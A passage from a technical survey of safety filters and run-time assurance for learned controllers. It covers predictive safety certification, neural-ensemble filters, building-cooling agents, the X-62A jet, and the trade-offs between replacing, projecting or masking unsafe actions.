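Suppose a car may move up to 1 m from the centre of the road. In each step, model error and noise push it up to 6.5 cm off its planned path, and the feedback halves the existing deviation. The deviation is then at most 6.5 cm after one step, 9.75 cm after two and 11.4 cm after three, and it never exceeds 13 cm. To keep the car within 1 m of the centre, the plan must stay within 93.5 cm at the first step, 90.25 cm at the second, 88.6 cm at the third and 87 cm in the long run. Reducing the plan's limits in this way is called *constraint tightening*. Without feedback, the errors could add up to 1.04 m after 16 steps, which would leave no room for a plan.

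Wabersich and colleagues apply the long-run limit, here 87 cm, at every step. They call the set of deviations to allow for R, and the filter solves the following problem:

minimise |u_L − v₀ − K(x − z₀)| subject to

- z₀ = the planned state carried over from the previous step,
- z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i,
- z_i ∈ X, tightened by R,
- v_i ∈ U, tightened by KR,
- z_N ∈ Z_f.

The optimisation still minimises the distance between the proposed input and the one the machine carries out. The input constraints must be tightened because the feedback uses part of the available input. If the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the feedback may need 0.6 m/s² of that, the plan can use only 5.4 m/s². The terminal set Z_f must lie inside the tightened constraints.

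The plan starts from the previous planned state, even though the filter has just measured the true one, because the planned state contains no noise and so the leftover plan always remains valid. If the plan had to start from the measured state, an unusually large disturbance could make it impossible, since noise that follows a bell curve has no upper limit. The car may still leave the road after such a disturbance, and the probability in the guarantee allows for this.

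### What the theorem guarantees

Wabersich and colleagues require that, at every step, the state meets its constraints with probability at least p_x and the input meets its constraints with probability at least p_u. They prove that if the problem has a solution at the start, both conditions hold at every later step, whatever input the learned controller outputs.

The proof first shows that the deviation stays in R with the required probability at each step. Changing the plan moves the planned state and the real machine together, so a proposal can affect the deviation only through the model error, and R allows for the worst model error. The proof then shows that the planned state stays within the tightened constraints, because the leftover plan ensures that the problem always has a solution. The real state is the planned state plus the deviation, so it meets the original constraints with the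 required probability at each step. In the example, a plan within 87 cm of the centre and a deviation of at most 13 cm keep the car within 1 m.

To calculate R, the designer adds two parts. The first covers model uncertainty. The data leave a range of plausible values for the model's coefficients, and this part covers the worst error within that range. The second covers outcome uncertainty, which is the noise. If each part holds with a probability of 99%, R holds with a probability of about 98%. If 8 of the 13 cm come from model uncertainty and 5 cm from noise, further driving can reduce only the 8 cm.

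The part for noise depends heavily on what the designer assumes about the noise distribution. For a system with six state variables, a 99% set based on Chebyshev's inequality, which works for any distribution, is about six times as wide as one for Gaussian noise.

As with the conformal regions around pedestrians, a level of 98% applies to each step, not to a whole run. In a run of 60 steps, it permits an average of 1.2 violations. Violations would probably cluster in a few runs, because a wrong model stays wrong for the whole run. If a violation means a collision, 98% is far too low, and a higher level requires wider margins.

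The theorem covers constraints but not stability. The feedback K must stabilise the linear model, but only to keep the car near its planned trajectory, which can go anywhere within the limits.

The filter fits all three of Tambon and colleagues' classes because it acts after the policy, bases its margins on model uncertainty and comes with a proof.

### A simulated car on a narrow road

Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to follow a periodic path without moving more than 1 m from the centre of a straight road. The car's six state variables were its position along the road, position across it, heading, speed, steering angle and acceleration. The filter's linear model came from 300 steps (30 seconds) of recorded driving, and the probability level was 98%. Each plan covered 30 steps, or three seconds.

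In the terminal set, the car is in the middle of the road, heading straight ahead with its wheels straight and no acceleration. It can stay on this road forever by doing nothing, so the plan does not have to stop the car.

Tightening reduced the permitted distance from the centre from 1 m to 0.87 m. It reduced the maximum planned acceleration much more, from the car's limit of 2 m/s² to 0.44 m/s².

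The learning algorithm was Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings for a simple linear controller and uses the results to choose the next ones. In the first 30 episodes, the car left the road many times without the filter and never with it. The filter intervened often in the first episode and much less after 30 episodes. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, learning with the filter was slightly slower on average, and the final controller performed slightly worse.

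These 30 episodes contain 1,800 steps, so a 98% level would allow 36 violations on average. There were none, which suggests the margins were wider than necessary, probably because R covers the worst model error at every step.

The theorem does not strictly cover this simulation. The method for calculating the model error assumes that the true system is linear with unknown coefficients, but the simulated car is nonlinear. For example, at the same heading, it moves sideways twice as fast at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s. For nonlinear systems, Wabersich and colleagues suggest approximating the error bound on a grid, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

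### Making the terminal set larger

A small terminal set restricts the filter, because every plan has to reach it in time. Wabersich and colleagues enlarge the set by reusing old plans. Each state on an old plan has a known safe continuation, so it can join the terminal set, and so can any state between two such states. Suppose one plan includes a state 0.4 m left of the centre and another includes a state 0.2 m right of it. From the state halfway between them, 0.1 m left of the centre, the car can apply the average of the two plans' inputs.

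This works because the model is linear and the allowed states have no gaps. If a car were parked in the middle of a wider road, one plan could pass it on the left and another on the right, but the average of the two would hit the car.

### Replacing the linear model with an ensemble

A linear model is too crude for many robots. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with five neural networks trained to predict the next state and its noise. For each sequence of inputs, every network predicts its own path, surrounded by a region of likely deviations that grows with each step. The filter accepts a plan only if all five regions stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set.

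Before learning starts, the method needs 8,000 recorded steps from a controller that is safe but may be bad at the task. At 50 steps per second, this takes less than three minutes. The designer can also add a rough physical model, and the networks then learn only that model's errors. In the tests, the rough model's parameters were off by 20%.

There were four simulated tasks:

| Task | State variables | Limits on |
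|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 2 | Angle and speed |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | Pole angle and cart position |
| Reach a point with a two-joint arm | 8 | Position of the arm's tip |
| Take off and hover with a drone | 12 | Body angle |

Gronauer and colleagues compared the method with five others, including constrained policy optimisation and the linear safety layer. Even without the physical model, their method had far fewer violations overall, although the linear safety layer did about as well on the drone. The method's final reward was slightly lower than that of the best competitor, which adds a penalty for violations to the reward. Adding the physical model cut violations about tenfold without reducing reward. With it, the pendulum had no violations and the drone almost none. The cart remained difficult because the pole starts in an unstable position and can fall before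 the networks have learned how it moves.

The ensemble version no longer needs an accurate model or a known terminal set, but its argument for safety is much weaker. It assumes that the networks' predictions capture the machine's true path, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They describe the argument as an intuition supported by experiments.

The terminal set is also less reliable. It starts as the set of initial states and grows to include all states between those where the filter has found a plan. This step is justified for a linear model because the plans can be averaged too, but neural networks are not linear, so a state between two safe ones may be unsafe. To reduce the risk, the program uses an estimate of the set from several training rounds earlier.

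The filter can fail to find a plan. Each new plan starts from the measured state and uses networks that keep changing, so the rest of the previous plan may no longer pass. When the search fails, the program carries out the rest of the previous plan anyway. If the search fails for as many steps in a row as the plan is long, the program replaces the limits with heavy penalties for exceeding them. The search usually failed in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case with the robot arm it failed in about 39%.

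### Plans that stay where the networks agree

An optimiser that searches through many plans may choose one that looks safe only because the networks are wrong about it. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, argue that the ensemble version does nothing to prevent this. Their filter, UPSi, adds a constraint that keeps every plan in regions where the networks largely agree. It calculates

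G = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between networks)

for each state variable and requires the average to exceed a threshold. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the variance between the networks is 0.01, G is 0.8. If the networks disagree more, with a variance of 0.16, G falls to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the filter would reject the second case.

This is stricter than the pedestrian-avoiding robot's penalty for disagreement, because a shorter route cannot make up for disagreement here. But it still misses cases where all the networks make the same mistake.

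Frauenknecht and colleagues tested UPSi on the pendulum, cart and drone tasks, with eight training runs each. UPSi had about the same return as the method of Gronauer and colleagues, but fewer violations. The difference in violations was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum.

They also prove that a valid plan always exists under further assumptions, but the version they tested does not meet the proof's conditions. It has no feedback to hold the machine near its plan, uses a simpler calculation of the deviations and sometimes softens the constraints. The tests therefore support the added constraint, but the tested filter has no guarantee.

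### Computing times and a walking robot

The problem that Wabersich and colleagues solve is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and established solvers can find it quickly. Planning through neural networks is much slower. On one core of a laptop-class processor, Gronauer and colleagues' filter for the pendulum took 0.12 seconds to plan three steps ahead, 0.68 seconds for five and almost 15 seconds for twelve. A controller that acts 50 times a second has only 0.02 seconds for each action. A simulation can pause while the filter plans, but a real pendulum would fall. Frauenknecht and colleagues also list slow computation as a main limitation and leave hardware tests to future work.

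One way to cope with slow planning is to filter decisions that the machine makes less often. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) use a filter to adjust the curvature of the path that a learned planner requests for a simulated drifting car. A separate controller works out the steering and drive force. However, their optimisation problem includes no terminal set, so a valid plan at one step does not guarantee a valid plan at the next.

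*Shield-Loco* (2026) divides the work in a similar way on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The filter changes where the robot puts its feet, while a separate low-level controller keeps it stable. In one test, the original plan would have put a foot on an object, and the filter moved the step to a gap between objects. In another, the filter steered the robot around a box and a set of poles.

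The filter ran on an external computer connected to the robot by cable. It took about 200 ms per cycle with a horizon of six and about 400 ms with a horizon of eight. The longer horizon made its interventions gentler, because the filter could account for obstacles earlier. The robot completed all its hardware runs.

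## Learned controllers under fixed limits: plants, aircraft and cars

Most of the methods so far have run only in simulation or on small robots, but engineers have also let neural networks control cooling plants and fly an experimental fighter jet. In both cases people set fixed limits and kept an ordinary controller or a pilot ready to take over. If the limits and the backup can always prevent harm, it may be possible to certify such a system without proving anything about the network.

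### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators found that following the recommendations took too much work, so the companies let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the direct-control system works.

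Every five minutes, the program collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the program discards settings with low-confidence predictions. It then picks the most efficient remaining settings that meet safety constraints written by the operators. The data centre's local control system checks these settings against its own constraints before applying them.

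If the system still breaks a constraint, it automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the plant. Operators can also switch it off at any time, and the plant then runs on hand-written rules. Gamble and Gao gave up some savings for safety by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used.

At launch, the data centres used about 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and nine months later about 30% less. The comparison is with the same sites' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the improvement.

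Gamble and Gao do not call their method reinforcement learning. A later DeepMind paper describes its reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning and leaves open whether the system was a form of predictive control.

### Two commercial buildings

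*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials with the building-management company Trane at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water used for air conditioning.

Each trial lasted three months, and the agent and Trane's ordinary controller alternated daily. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each change of controller. The agent used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. This comparison is fairer than the one for the data centres, especially because the engineers had tuned the ordinary controller before the trials.

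The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the plant's own records. Every five minutes, the program generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. An ensemble of ten networks predicts the energy use of each combination and the most extreme value each of 24 constrained sensor readings will reach. The program rejects a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation breaks a limit.

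Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A combination with a prediction of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.2°F passes, because the sum is 44.8°F. One with a prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 1.1°F fails, because the sum is 45.3°F, even though its predicted temperature is lower. One standard deviation is a thin margin, because if the errors followed a bell curve with that spread, a combination that only just passed would still exceed the limit about 16% of the time.

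The agent also explores in 5% of its decisions by favouring combinations whose energy use is uncertain, but only after removing those that might break a limit. The pedestrian-avoiding robot, by contrast, began training by seeking out motions whose collision risk was uncertain.

### Limits on settings and limits on readings

The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. The constraints on settings always hold, because the program never proposes a combination that breaks one. The constraints on readings depend on the networks' predictions, and Luo and colleagues say that nobody could guarantee that these constraints would hold. The agent met them most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Some were so tight that both controllers broke them.

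Writing down the constraints was part of the difficulty, because the building managers could recognise a violation but had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some of the rules conflicted, and occasionally no combination satisfied them all. When that happened, the program handed control back to the ordinary controller. It did the same when a violation exceeded the tolerated amount, and either company could also switch the agent off by hand.

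The plant also had a version of the braking problem. To protect the chillers, one rule forbade switching them on or off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. An agent that switched off a chiller when demand was low could therefore run short of cooling an hour later. The engineers wrote a rule to choose the number of chillers instead of using the networks.

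The training data caused another problem. The ordinary controller nearly always used the same settings in the same conditions, so a network could predict its records well without relying on the settings, which made it useless for choosing between them. Luo and colleagues gave each prediction a smaller, hand-picked set of inputs, and later trained only on data from days when the agent was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the ordinary controller. They also tested whether each new network responded to changes as engineers expected, for instance by predicting higher energy use when too many chillers ran at low demand.

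The trials were too short to repeat with individual safeguards removed, so nobody knows which of them mattered most.

### A learned pilot in a fighter jet

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test learned agents in dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents practised in billions of simulations and received rewards for good decisions. This is reinforcement learning, although the magazine does not use the term.

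The simulated agents beat human pilots five times out of five. However, Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that prevent a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The team added structural limits before the first real flights in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on those flights, but some differences from the simulations.

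*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the aircraft's own safeguards as part of a plan for a hypothetical test. The aircraft's control system confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. If the aircraft leaves that range, a *safety trip* switches off the experimental software and restores normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time, and the smaller range leaves room to recover.

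In the hypothetical test, a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly an aircraft in formation with another, and a separate filter would prevent collisions. A safety trip would switch off both the network and the filter, and the pilot would then have to keep the two aircraft apart.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding, and a safety pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away would have had very little time to react.

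The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the programme manager as saying that they had not taken control in the 21 earlier flights either. But 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with a true takeover rate of up to about 13% per flight. Neither account gives the number of automatic safety trips, and the Air Force has classified the outcomes of the dogfights.

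Kohler also mentions over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Breaking Defense (2024) adds that the team sometimes revised the software within a day. Flight hours with an old version are weak evidence about a new one, so it helps to keep the limits in a separate part of the aircraft's software that doesn't change.

### A proven filter on the same aircraft

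In September 2024, the X-62A flew with a safety filter backed by a mathematical proof. The filter can supervise a network, but in these flights it supervised a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights, some with a pilot deliberately trying to break the limits.

The filter uses a backup manoeuvre, which is a level 180-degree turn. It continually simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and records the smallest margin *h* that would remain to any limit along the way. The command sent to the aircraft is a mixture,

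u = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, where λ = e^(−βh),

and λ stays at 1 if h is negative. With β = 0.005 per foot, for example, the backup has a weight of 0.7% at a margin of 1,000 feet, 37% at 200 feet and 100% at zero. If the pilot asks for 3 g and the backup for 1 g, the filter commands about 2.3 g at 200 feet. The pilot therefore feels a gradual change, while a filter that switches to the backup at the last moment can cause a jolt.

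In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, an aircraft's turn radius is V²/(g tan φ), or about 2.4 km at 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees. An aircraft flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area has to begin turning at least that far away, and earlier still because it needs time to roll. This distance corresponds to the 40 m that the car needs for braking.

In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above that range and then dive below it. Another test limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter's command stayed within the range, but the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues had assumed a response without overshoot, and they attribute the excess to the delay between command and response. They count every test as a success, but if the load must never exceed 4 g,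 the filter would need a somewhat lower limit.

The proof also relies on a simplified aircraft with eight state variables, no wind and no control over airspeed.

These flights did not test the filter with a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only on a simulated X-62A.

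Two further test programmes took place in April 2026. In one, an AI agent used a heat-seeking sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that such flights always carry a safety pilot. The other programme tested an agent from an outside supplier and safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not say how either agent learned to fly or whether the safety rules ever had to intervene.

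### Certifying only the monitor and the backup

Establishing beyond doubt that a learned controller is safe could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, according to a figure that Hobbs and colleagues cite for autonomous systems. Their alternative is *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor checks the system while it operates and intervenes when necessary. Because the monitor is independent of the main controller, the main controller can be designed mainly to perform the task.

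An accident then requires both a dangerous command from the network and a failure to stop it. If an engineer proves that the monitor and backup always stop such commands under stated conditions, the network can still waste energy or lose a dogfight, but it cannot cause the accident. Only the monitor, the backup and the equipment they rely on need the highest level of assurance. The engineer can also replace the network without repeating the proof, provided the new one uses the same commands and the monitor allows for anything it might output.

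The argument works best when the monitor is much simpler than the controller. A limit on a water temperature setting is a single comparison in the code, which anyone can check. The cooling agent's 24 limits on sensor readings are harder to check, because ten neural networks predict whether a setting will break them. Certifying those networks could be as hard as certifying the agent. Luo and colleagues could accept this because water that is slightly too warm for a few minutes does little harm, and the ordinary controller can take over afterwards. An aircraft's backup must take over before a crash.

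Even a simple monitor depends on its sensors. In one building, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, so that the pipe sensor read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, and it was if the pipe sensor was right. But if the chiller's sensor was right, the water was 2°F too warm and still passed the check. When an agent saves energy by running close to a limit, a small sensor error can put it over the limit.

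Sharing sensors with the network also limits how much a monitor can improve safety. Suppose an accident would happen once in a billion hours if the network and the monitor failed independently. But both use the same altitude sensor, which fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours. If every such failure leads to an accident, the accident rate is at least one in 100,000 hours, however good the monitor's software is.

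Interventions can cause harm too. In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues check whether each control action would be unsafe if it were missing when needed, occurred when it should not, came at the wrong moment, or lasted too long or too short a time. A filter that turns an aircraft away from a boundary could turn it towards another aircraft in its formation. The monitor therefore has to cover all the important dangers together, which makes it more complicated. Any failure of the monitor is more serious if the policy has learned to depend on its filter, as some of the spacecraft docking agents did.

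### Why a car is harder

A building already has a controller that can take over, and an aircraft at altitude usually has room to turn. A car's simplest backup is to brake, but braking on a motorway or halfway through a merge can cause a collision. A safer backup might have to steer the car to the hard shoulder, which would require checking whether the lane beside the car is free.

Monitoring is also harder on the road. An aircraft can measure its altitude directly, but no sensor measures whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. A radar that checks the stopping distance is simple enough to verify, but it doesn't cover a cyclist approaching from the side. If the monitor uses a neural network to recognise people, that network needs certification too. If the planner uses the same network, the monitor will miss the same pedestrians as the planner.

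Road-vehicle standards distinguish two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a broken computer. ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but meets a situation its designers did not prepare for. For example, a learned planner may pull out into too small a gap without malfunctioning, because it is doing what it learned to do. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues considered ISO/PAS 21448 an important step but found no strict criteria in it for problems such as unfamiliar inputs or uncertainty. At the time, a standards committee was also working on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI.

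Aviation regulators were at a similar stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published a concept paper with its first guidance on machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration had proposed three properties as an alternative to DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software. These require that the intended behaviour is correct and complete, that the system carries it out under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety. Tambon and colleagues noted that the proposal lacked a clear checklist and did not seem to be widely adopted.

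A monitor would make the first property much easier to meet, because "stay above 18,700 feet" is a complete requirement, whereas nobody can completely describe the correct behaviour of a dogfighting agent or a car in city traffic. The second property still includes foreseeable sensor faults. For the third, an engineer would have to show that no output from the network can bypass the monitor or interfere with it, for example by overloading a shared computer.

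## The cases compared: assumptions, guarantees and costs

The table compares nine of the cases. "Every run" means every run of the engineer's model, which may differ from the real machine.

| Case | Needed beforehand | When it acts | Guarantee | What breaks it | Run-time cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane merging (Hart and colleagues) | Model of the car, forecast of traffic | Each manoeuvre | None | Drivers who depart from the forecast | About 0.3 s per plan | Simulation |
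| Linear safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) | Recorded steps | Each action | None | Inertia, several limits at once | A few multiplications | Simulation |
| Shield (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Finite model of everything that affects safety | Each action | Every run | A danger missing from the model | A lookup | Simulation |
| Pedestrian avoidance (Lütjens and colleagues) | Recorded encounters | Each choice of motion | None | New behaviour that looks familiar | 32 ms per step | Simulation |
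| Learned stability region (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | Rough model, limits on its error, a working controller | After each policy update | A probability | Wrong assumptions about the error | None | Simulation |
| Verified neural controller (Yang and colleagues) | Exact equations | Before use | Every run | A machine that differs from the equations | None | Simulation |
| Predictive certification (Wabersich and colleagues) | Linear model, range of its error, terminal set | Each action | A probability per step | Errors outside the assumed range | One optimisation per step | Simulation |
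| Building cooling (Luo and colleagues) | Plant records, written limits, ordinary controller | Every five minutes | Every run for settings, none for readings | Wrong predictions, faulty sensors | Ten networks, 100,000 combinations | Two real buildings |
| X-62A filter (Singletary and colleagues) | Aircraft model, backup turn | Continuously | Every run | Wind, delayed response | Simulating one turn | Real flights, human pilot |

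Every guarantee about a machine's behaviour depends on a model of the machine and a limit on the model's error. Methods that learn only from recorded data have no such guarantee.

Only two of the nine safeguards ran on full-size machines. Of these two, the cooling agent had no guarantee for temperatures, and the aircraft filter supervised a human pilot rather than a learned policy. None of the nine cases therefore combines a learned policy, a full-size machine and a guarantee about the machine's behaviour.

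### Caution against performance

A safeguard reduces performance when it blocks an action that would have been safe. A perfect filter never does this, so training with one does not reduce performance in the long run (see "Training with the safety layer in place: a proof and its conditions"). Real filters can allow only actions they can confirm are safe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call an action *provably safe* if a verification program has confirmed it. Every provably safe action is safe, but the program cannot confirm some safe actions, so the filter blocks those too.

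In the earlier braking example, the engineer's cautious estimate of the brakes left her with 4.4 m less usable road. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in the extreme case only trivial actions are allowed, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

More data can recover part of this loss, but it can't remove outcome uncertainty. The simulated car that planned for the worst 2% of outcomes almost never merged (see "Acting on the model's own uncertainty: avoiding pedestrians"), and more data would not make other drivers' choices certain. Someone has to decide how much delay a lower risk is worth. A margin of one standard deviation was acceptable for cooling water but would be dangerously small for a car near pedestrians.

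### Strength of proof against size of system

The strongest guarantees in the table come from small models. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set exactly, but Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible beyond four state variables. Oh and colleagues put the limit at six.

Other programs calculate a simple shape, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain every state the machine could reach. Computing time then usually grows as a power of the number of variables rather than exponentially. But simple shapes fit some safe regions badly. For example, a car parked in the middle of a wide road leaves a hole in the safe region, and no single box can represent a region with a hole.

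An engineer can also simplify the model by using fewer variables and adding a disturbance large enough to cover everything left out. A *conformance check* then compares this model with recordings of the real machine. Suppose the model allows any deceleration between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s². Recorded stops at 4.6, 4.9 and 5.3 m/s² are consistent with it, but a stop at 4.2 m/s² would mean the range is too narrow. Even if every recorded stop falls within the range, the next one might not. Widening the range makes the model more trustworthy but also makes the filter more cautious.

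Another option is to prove a weaker guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues describe *legal safety*, which permits collisions that other road users cause and the car cannot avoid. A car hit from behind at a red light still meets this requirement. Legal safety can be proved in traffic, where a guarantee against every collision is impossible, but it does not protect passengers from the collisions it permits.

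Methods without a proof avoid these size limits, and the collision predictor of Kahn and colleagues even works from camera images. But nobody can state in advance how often the predictor will be wrong.

### Computing at run time against work beforehand

A verified policy needs no safeguard while it runs, but its proof has to cover every state the machine might encounter. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) explains that this is impractical for a car because engineers would have to identify every possible traffic situation and check the policy in all of them. A filter checks only the current situation, but it has to finish before the next action is due.

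How long the filter takes depends on what it does with an unsafe action. If it switches to a ready-made fallback, the time stays the same however many actions the policy can choose from. If it has to list all the safe actions, the time grows with the number of actions it must check. With 1,000 actions and 0.1 ms per check, this takes 100 ms, which is too slow for a controller that acts every 50 ms. Finding the nearest safe action requires an optimisation, which is quick for linear models but took up to 15 seconds with an ensemble of neural networks (see "A method that belongs to all three classes: probabilistic predictive certification").

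Engineers can move some of this work to an earlier stage. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, train a network to predict the correction that their barrier-function layer will make. The program applies the predicted correction first, and the resulting action often passes the final check without any optimisation. Because that check remains, a bad prediction slows the program but does not make it less safe.

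In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute a fallback controller and its safe region in advance, so the program only has to evaluate short formulas at run time. In their test on a real cart with a pole, a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) evaluated them 50 times a second.

### Freedom to change the policy

An engineer can replace the policy behind a filter without a new proof. Oh and colleagues note that she can also use the same filter for any number of tasks, as long as the machine's behaviour and the failure set stay the same.

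Krasowski points out that the proof for a verified policy no longer holds once the policy is updated. Yang and colleagues needed 1.1 hours to verify a controller for a drone moving in a vertical plane. Repeating this for 100 updates would take more than four and a half days. Verification this slow is acceptable for a controller that changes once a year, but not for one that keeps learning while it operates.

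The engineer can change the policy without repeating the safety analysis, but still has to test the new policy's performance, because it may trigger the filter constantly and do its task badly. Any error in the filter also affects every policy that uses it.

A learned collision predictor can also evaluate motions proposed by any policy, but its predictions may become less reliable if a new policy changes how pedestrians react.

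### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of restricting a policy to provably safe actions. *Action replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random or supplied by a fallback controller. *Action projection* moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as the linear safety layer does. *Action masking* lets the policy choose only from safe actions, as a pre-shield does.

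When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the 50% action is unsafe, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

Continuous actions are harder to mask, and Krasowski and colleagues propose what they believe is the first method for doing so. It scales the whole range of actions down to the safe range. For example, if a motor accepts values from −30 to 30 and those from −10 to 10 are safe, the program divides every proposed value by three. The method requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if values from −30 to 10 are safe, it uses only −10 to 10 and loses half of the safe actions.

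The three corrections also change what the agent tries during training. Suppose the agent proposes values evenly between −30 and 30, and only those from −10 to 10 are safe. Two-thirds of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes half of these to −10 and half to 10, so the agent learns much more about the two edges than about the values between them. In this example, random replacement and masking both spread them evenly over the safe range.

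The experiments used two simulated tasks, holding a pendulum upright and keeping a drone steady in a vertical plane against random disturbances of limited size. All three corrections used the same safe set, which made the comparison fair. Krasowski and colleagues ran each correction with five versions of standard algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two forms of PPO) and ten random seeds per version.

None of the three corrections allowed any violations, while the unprotected agents broke the limits in both tasks, even after training. On the drone, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened clearly less often than projection. Krasowski and colleagues also report fewer interventions for replacement than for masking, but that comparison is less informative because they measured masking differently, by the size of the safe range.

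Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection went wrong because the nearest safe action usually lies at the edge of what is allowed, which leaves the machine with few safe actions at the next step. In the braking car example from the first section, if the policy proposes too much throttle, projection picks the most throttle that keeps the car inside its safe set. The car can then end up exactly on the boundary, where only full braking is safe and a small rounding error can leave the optimiser with no solution. They therefore recommend projection only to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

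The results also depended on what the algorithm learned from. Penalising each unsafe proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the protected agents did better than the average unprotected one. Learning from the executed action instead of the proposed one helped projection but hurt replacement, most clearly with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. This fits the spacecraft docking results, where PPO agents that learned from corrected actions almost never docked.

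The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. In both experiments, the reward is highest at a resting point inside the safe set, so staying safe and doing well largely coincide, whereas a merging car has to approach danger to complete its task. The other comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues cite are also mixed. In one on cruise control, the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another on driving, the agent reached the goal less often with masking, perhaps because it had only three actions to choose from. In a third, on an energy system, replacement worked better with a fallback controller than with random actions.

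### Filters against cost budgets

Cao and colleagues tested filters against methods that limit average cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Their main filter follows the *Simplex* design, which pairs an untrusted controller with a simple fallback that engineers can prove stable. The proof provides a region from which the fallback always keeps the machine within its limits. For a machine with position x and speed v, the safety margin might be

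m = 1 − (x²/4 + v²).

At v = 0.5, the margin is 0.5 when x = 1 and 0.11 when x = 1.6. With a threshold of 0.2, the learned policy controls the machine in the first state and the fallback takes over in the second.

Cao and colleagues found that this sudden switch can disrupt learning. In one experiment, the fallback steered a cart towards position 0, while the target was 0, 10 or 20 cm from that position. With the target at 0, the policy gradually learned to avoid triggering the filter. With the other two targets, it stopped improving after about 20,000 steps and kept triggering the filter.

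Their own method, AutoSafe, mixes the two controllers:

action = (1 − λ) · policy's action + λ · fallback's action,

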